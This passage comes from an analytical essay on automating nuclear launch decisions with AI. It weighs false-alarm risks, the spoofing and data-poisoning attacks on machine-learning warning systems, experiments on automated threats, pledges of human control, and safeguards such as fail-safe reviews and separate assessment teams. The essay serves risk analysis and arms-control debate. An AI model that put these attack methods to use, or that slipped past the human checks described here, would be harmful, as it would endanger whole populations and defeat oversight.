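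The peacetime planning session is the best part of the proposal, and it requires no AI. Presidents rarely practise for this decision, and one who had thought it through calmly beforehand would probably decide better under pressure. The danger of manual mode is automation bias, because a president with only a few minutes to decide might accept the option on the screen even if the situation differed from the one discussed months earlier.

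Lowther and McGiffin propose a safeguard against false alarms. Several programs of different designs would assess the same data, and the system would pass on a warning only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to dual phenomenology, but programs that read the same infrared data can all mistake the same sunlit cloud for a missile launch.

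Requiring the programs to agree also leaves people to judge some real attacks. If each of three programs recognises 95 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, all three will agree on only 86 per cent. The other 14 per cent are likely to be the most confusing cases, and by Lowther and McGiffin's own argument, people would not have enough time to judge them.

The earlier crisis example gives a rough idea of the risk of automatic mode. If suspicious detections rose to ten times NORAD's 1979 rate, there would be about 30 in two weeks. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one launch on a false alarm in that time would be about 3 per cent. If the missiles' speed or low flight forced the system to act without radar, and its remaining checks wrongly confirmed one in ten, that chance would rise to about 95 per cent.

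Those inputs are illustrative, but they show how large the deterrent benefit would have to be. If a mistaken launch and a real attack are equally bad, automatic mode is worth using only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch. With a 3 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, it could not be worth using in a crisis where the chance of an attack was only 1 per cent without it.

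Designers could reduce the risk of a mistake by making the system respond only to hundreds of missiles, since false alarms of that size are rarer. But the system would then ignore a small strike on the country's leaders, one of the main dangers it is meant to address. A simulated all-out attack like the one of November 1979 could also still trigger it.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted the proposal. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

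### Cyberattacks on the data a machine would use

Lowther lists cyber operations among the threats that could stop a president from responding in time, and a successful intrusion might cut the president off from the forces. With an automatic system, an enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by isolating the president, but the same intrusion could corrupt the data on which the system would act.

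An intruder who wants to cause a launch must currently produce false warning data and get it past officers, a president and launch crews. Suppose the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of putting convincing false data into the network, and officers who check the original sensors catch 95 per cent of such fakes. The chance of a false warning getting past the officers is then 0.5 per cent, and the president may still refuse to launch. If a machine launches on the data without human approval, the chance of a launch is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but any human check that works some of the time lowers the risk.

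Machine learning also gives intruders new methods. Horowitz and colleagues describe two of them, spoofing and data poisoning. Spoofing means making small changes to an input so that a program misidentifies it with high confidence. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples the program learns from. In 2019 they knew of no complete solution to spoofing and thought machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.

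An enemy can mislead the computers without breaking into them. O'Brien expects adversaries to feed false or confusing information to American sensors before a war. Once fighting starts, they may also attack satellites and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Engineers would have to decide in advance what an automatic system should do when its data stopped arriving. If it treated the loss of data as a sign of attack, a broken link or a conventional strike might help trigger a nuclear launch, but if it ignored the loss, an enemy could disable it by cutting the links. A human commander would face the same uncertainty but could look for other evidence.

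Lowther replied to such criticism that people also make mistakes, because of stress, bias and pressure to agree with one another. He argued that layers of protection have prevented disaster so far and that AI could have them too. He also expected AI's limitations to shrink quickly, and AI has improved greatly since he wrote. But a better program would still depend on sensors and links that an enemy could deceive or destroy. And if people are one of the layers that have prevented disaster, their mistakes alone don't justify removing them.

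### Automation as a way to make threats believable

A government might also automate nuclear launch to frighten an opponent, even if it had plenty of time to decide. A threat of nuclear attack on a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Fear of the consequences would not stop a machine. War on the Rocks traces this reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that responded automatically. A more automatic response would leave an enemy with less to gain from testing whether the box's owner was bluffing.

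Most supporters of a dead hand want it to deter an attack on their own country. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could also use one to help it seize territory. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

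In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

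The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent in each group supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia.

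The wording of this first test made the contrast very sharp, since it told people that either a computer or Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences for a second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 members of the public. In October 2024, they gave the new wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each one read both versions, in random order. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the other one:

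| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Puzzlingly, the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat. The experiment did not test either explanation. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition,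 the difference between the two versions was only 0.18 points.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how participants reacted to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first experiment, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied that warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, with or without automation. A leader could therefore make a threat considerably more believable by stating it clearly, without giving a machine any control.

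As expected, the public thought automated threats made accidents more likely. But this fear might also help the state making the threat, by making people more willing to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending and British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those attitudes close to their limits.

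These results show how some British people and politicians respond to a written scenario, not how a prime minister would act after talking to allies, military advisers and perhaps Putin. MPs have more influence than ordinary voters, but few would take part in such a decision. All three experiments used the same crisis and two countries, and none tested a purely defensive system of the kind Lowther and McGiffin want. They also measured only the reaction to a threat, so they cannot show whether a leader would accept the loss of control needed to make that threat.

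In a crisis, intelligence agencies would struggle to confirm that an automatic launch system was on. Outsiders can see a missile launcher, but not whether software will fire it without human permission. A leader could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a person in charge, which would be safer than building one. If opponents suspected this, the announcement would lose some of its effect, and the leader might be tempted to prove that the machine was in control.

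## Rules and design changes meant to keep people in control

No treaty bans a fully automatic nuclear launch system. Governments have made political promises, but each one covers only part of the chain from sensor to missile. Engineers and planners can also protect human judgement with better tests, separate checks and longer deadlines, and many of these measures need no agreement with an adversary.

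### What governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the American one. The leaders signed nothing, so the statement has no legal force, and neither summary defines "control".

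Britain, France and the United States make a wider promise, to keep people involved and in control wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They restated it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on 31 October. Britain had also promised, in a 2022 policy on military AI, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. These are policy statements that a later government could drop.

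In December 2024, the American Congress put a related principle into law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The clause is a statement of policy that bans no particular system and sets no penalty. Congress did not pass a stronger measure, proposed in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others, that would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

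### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December. In the resolution, member states demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution uses the word "demands" but is not binding.

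The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the states voting against were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. A few weeks earlier, the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

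France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's possible benefits. The complaint has some merit, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not the chance that AI could reduce false alarms. United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) contains similar comments from countries that did not vote against the resolution. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have shown how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Its delegate also said that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up work should proceed.

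Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also voted against a general resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. The US delegation explained that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It did not give this as its reason for opposing the nuclear resolution, though it may well have played a part.

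Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reported in November that Mexico was still promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction. On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, the 75 countries committed to abolishing them called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

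### What a promise about the final decision leaves open

A government could keep the Lima promise and still let software do all the work that comes before the decision. Programs could choose which detections reach an officer, estimate the chance of an attack, predict the enemy's next move and rank the responses. Some of this is close to happening. Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, helping to analyse and interpret large amounts of data, a use fully compatible with the Lima statement.

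The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch is roughly

*s* × *o* × *d*

where *s* is the chance that software presents it as an attack, *o* the chance that officers then accept it, and *d* the chance that the president then orders a launch. A promise about the final decision ensures that a person makes the last choice, but it does nothing to keep *d* low. Suppose officers have come to accept 95 per cent of the program's warnings and a president would act on half of those. A false alarm that gets past the software would then have a 48 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, with people in control throughout.

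The promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions applies even less to missed attacks. If a program discards a genuine signal, nobody asks the president for a decision.

The British, French and American pledge also covers actions "informing" a decision, but only "critical" ones, and each government can decide which those are. An engineer might call a program that sorts infrared detections routine processing rather than critical, even though it determines what everyone after it will see. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, similarly says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that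 turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### Which measure helps with which failure

The possible safeguards address quite different problems:

| Measure | Helps most with | Helps least with |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Hidden faults, intrusion | Too little time |
| Tests with planted faults | Hidden faults | Too little time |
| Separate assessment team | False alarms, uncritical approval | Too little time |
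| Limits on AI's tasks | Uncritical approval, intrusion | Faults in older equipment |
| Ending launch on warning | Too little time, false alarms | Hidden faults |
| Lower missile readiness | Too little time, false alarms, forged launch orders | Hidden faults |
| Launch notices | False alarms caused by real rockets | False data created inside the network |
| Hotlines and shared data | False alarms | Too little time |

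### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a country's nuclear weapons, and the systems around them, might allow a detonation or launch by accident, by mistake or without authority. The known examples are from the United States. In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a review committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Its work led the Navy to put coded locks on its missile submarines, whose crews could physically launch without an outside code until then. Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, and the Pentagon has not published the findings.

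Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret review was thorough, and the organisation under review can ignore the results. In 2010, a loose circuit card cut the Air Force's contact with 50 missiles. The Air Force already had a remedy for loose cards but had not fully applied it. A secret review can still get faults repaired, and a government could publish its date, its scope, the number of recommendations and the number carried out. That would give a legislature a lot of information while revealing very little to an enemy.

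AI systems are harder to review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that past reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that technicians can test them adequately. A program trained on examples may not fit either assumption, and it can change much faster than a missile. If a warning centre replaced its software every year but held a review every ten years, nine out of ten versions would go into service unexamined. It would make more sense to review each changed part before it goes into service and keep the full review for the system as a whole.

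### Planting faults to count the ones that remain

A test that finds no faults may mean that the system is sound or that the test is poor. Software engineers can tell these apart by planting faults deliberately and seeing how many the testers find. Suppose they plant *S* faults, and the testers find *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If planted and real faults are equally hard to find, the total number of real faults is about

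*nS*/*s*

For example, if testers find 16 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real faults, of which three remain. Real faults are usually harder to find than planted ones, because someone had to think of the planted ones first, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate would not have included the shared cable route of 1961 unless someone had thought to trace the lines.

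Instructors could test crews by running a simulated attack in which the main display stays blank while the raw sensor data show missiles, and measuring how long the crew takes to notice. Ordinary drills start with an alarm, so they give crews no practice in noticing an attack that the automated system has missed.

Planting test faults in a live warning system would be reckless, since a forgotten one could leave it unable to detect an attack. The faults have to be planted in a separate copy, which will never match the real network exactly, so crews would still need some carefully announced tests on the real equipment.

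### A second team and a list of forbidden tasks

The simplest way to stop officers from approving a program's output uncritically is to keep some of them from seeing it. One team could work with the AI's assessment and a second with the original infrared and radar data, each reporting before it learned the other's view. If each team wrongly accepted one false alarm in 50 and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 2,500. If the second team saw the first team's answer before reporting, that rate could rise towards one in 50.

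As with two sensors, a rule that dropped every warning the teams disagreed on would miss more real attacks, so the commander should be told about the disagreement and given both sets of evidence. The teams can work at the same time, so the second need not add minutes, but it requires people on every shift who are trained to read raw data. That is expensive, and commanders may be tempted to cut the team that almost always agrees with the machine.

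A sensible limit on AI would bar it from tasks where an error would take effect before a person could see it. A program could then sort detections, highlight some of them and suggest an explanation, but it could not delete a detection, cancel a warning, raise the alert level of any force, choose who joins an emergency conference, or authenticate and send a launch order.

People can evade such a list without meaning to. A program that ranks detections becomes a filter when busy officers stop reading to the bottom of the ranking. Nor could a foreign government check that another country was following the list, because the same computer can run permitted and forbidden software. Both criticisms are fair, but a country's own inspectors can check more. They can measure how often officers open low-ranked detections, and they can require hardware that carries data in only one direction, so that the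 AI's computer receives sensor readings but cannot reach the network that sends alerts and orders. An intruder who took over that computer could still mislead the officers reading its screen, but could not send an order from it.

### Taking launch on warning out of the war plans

Ending launch on warning would give a president much more time to decide, which none of these measures does. Planners would delete the options that depend on firing before the first warhead lands, and rewrite the emergency conference procedure so that officers no longer press for a decision by minute 17. Presidents and crews would practise waiting. Officials could then usually recognise a false alarm because no explosions followed, as they did in 1962 after a mistaken report of a missile attack on Tampa.

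Critics object that ending launch on warning would leave about 400 American silo missiles exposed and might invite an enemy to attack them. The missiles would be exposed, but destroying the silos would take hundreds of warheads, and the submarines could still retaliate if orders reached them. A government that ended launch on warning without paying for communications that survive a first strike would reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm, but it might be unable to order retaliation after a real attack.

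The main benefit of giving up launch on warning is a lower risk of launching on a false alarm, and a country gets that benefit whether or not anyone believes it has changed its plans. Verification therefore matters less than it seems to, though critics also often complain that nobody could verify the change, because war plans are secret and a president could reverse it with a telephone call. Doubt may even preserve some deterrence, because an enemy who cannot confirm that the United States has given up launch on warning cannot safely plan an attack on the assumption that it has.

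### Lowering missile readiness

Lowering the readiness of missiles would physically prevent a frightened president from launching early, which a change of plan would not, because it builds a delay into the hardware. Technicians can open a safety switch inside each silo, remove a part that the missile needs, or take off the warheads and store them elsewhere. The first option might take hours to reverse across a whole force, and the last might take weeks. Missiles in this state also could not respond to a forged launch order.

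The United States and the Soviet Union took nuclear weapons off alert in 1991 without waiting for a treaty. That September, President George H. W. Bush took the American bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon did the same with about 500 land-based missiles. The American missiles were already due for retirement, however, so Bush gave up less than a president would by taking the same step today.

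The most serious objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could set off a race to restore readiness. Suppose the United States and an adversary can each restore ten missiles an hour, and the adversary starts 12 hours before the United States notices. The adversary gains a lead of 120 missiles. With four warheads on each, it could aim at every American silo. Leaders who feared this would want to start first, and crews working at enemy silos would look like preparation for an attack.

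Submarines again address much of this concern, because a lead in silo missiles does not let a country destroy the other side's submarines. If each side could restore only one missile an hour, the same 12-hour start would gain 12 missiles instead of 120. Steps that take longer to reverse are therefore safer in a race. Inspectors can also confirm the removal of warheads more easily than the position of a switch. But slow steps leave the missiles unusable for longer if the threat turns out to be real. With New START gone, Russia and the United States would also have to negotiate new inspections first.

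### Launch notices, hotlines and shared warning data

Some false alarms are set off by real rockets, which the launching country can identify. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the launch area and the expected point of impact. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give this notice.

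Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In 1995, Norwegian and American scientists gave notice of their research rocket, but the Russian crews were alarmed anyway. A better arrangement would send each notice directly to the warning centres and require an officer there to acknowledge it. An attacker might disguise a real launch as a notified test, but a single expected missile could hide only a very small attack, and radar would soon show whether it was following the declared path.

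The two countries have had a binding agreement on unplanned events since 1971. Each must immediately tell the other if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, and if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applies to an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive was the first to publish a 1976 agreement between them on "NUCFLASH" messages. The American military uses that word for urgent reports of the same kinds of event, so the 1976 agreement was presumably meant to standardize the notifications required since 1971. Staff can send a message agreed in advance without having to draft it or worry about the translation.

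An attacker would lie over a hotline, so a denial is weak evidence. In the earlier crisis example, a confirmed warning was real about 56 per cent of the time. If an innocent government would deny attacking 99 per cent of the time and a guilty one 95 per cent, a denial lowers the chance of a real attack only to 55 per cent. An explanation that can be checked is much stronger evidence. Suppose the other side names the rocket and predicts where it will fall, and the radar track matches. If an innocent government could do this 90 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent, the chance of a real attack drops to about 12 per cent.

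Shared warning data could supply that kind of evidence. Around New Year 2000, when Russia and the United States worried that a date error would disrupt their computers, Russian officers sat beside American ones in Colorado Springs and watched American missile-warning data. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. The centre never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability, and later because relations had worsened.

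Each side would worry that shared data might reveal the limits of its sensors, or that the other would falsify the data during an attack. Governments can reveal less about their sensors by sharing only the time, place and direction of a launch. They cannot rule out false data, however, so officers should use shared data to supplement their own sensors, never to replace them. Sharing data would still serve the United States' own interests. Russia may have very few working warning satellites, and a Russian commander who sees a strange radar track and has no infrared data to check it against is a danger to Americans.

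In Blair's timeline, the president has seven minutes, during which someone would have to reach Moscow, get an answer and compare it with the radar data. A leader willing to wait for the first explosion can call Moscow without that deadline and stay on the line past the predicted time of impact.
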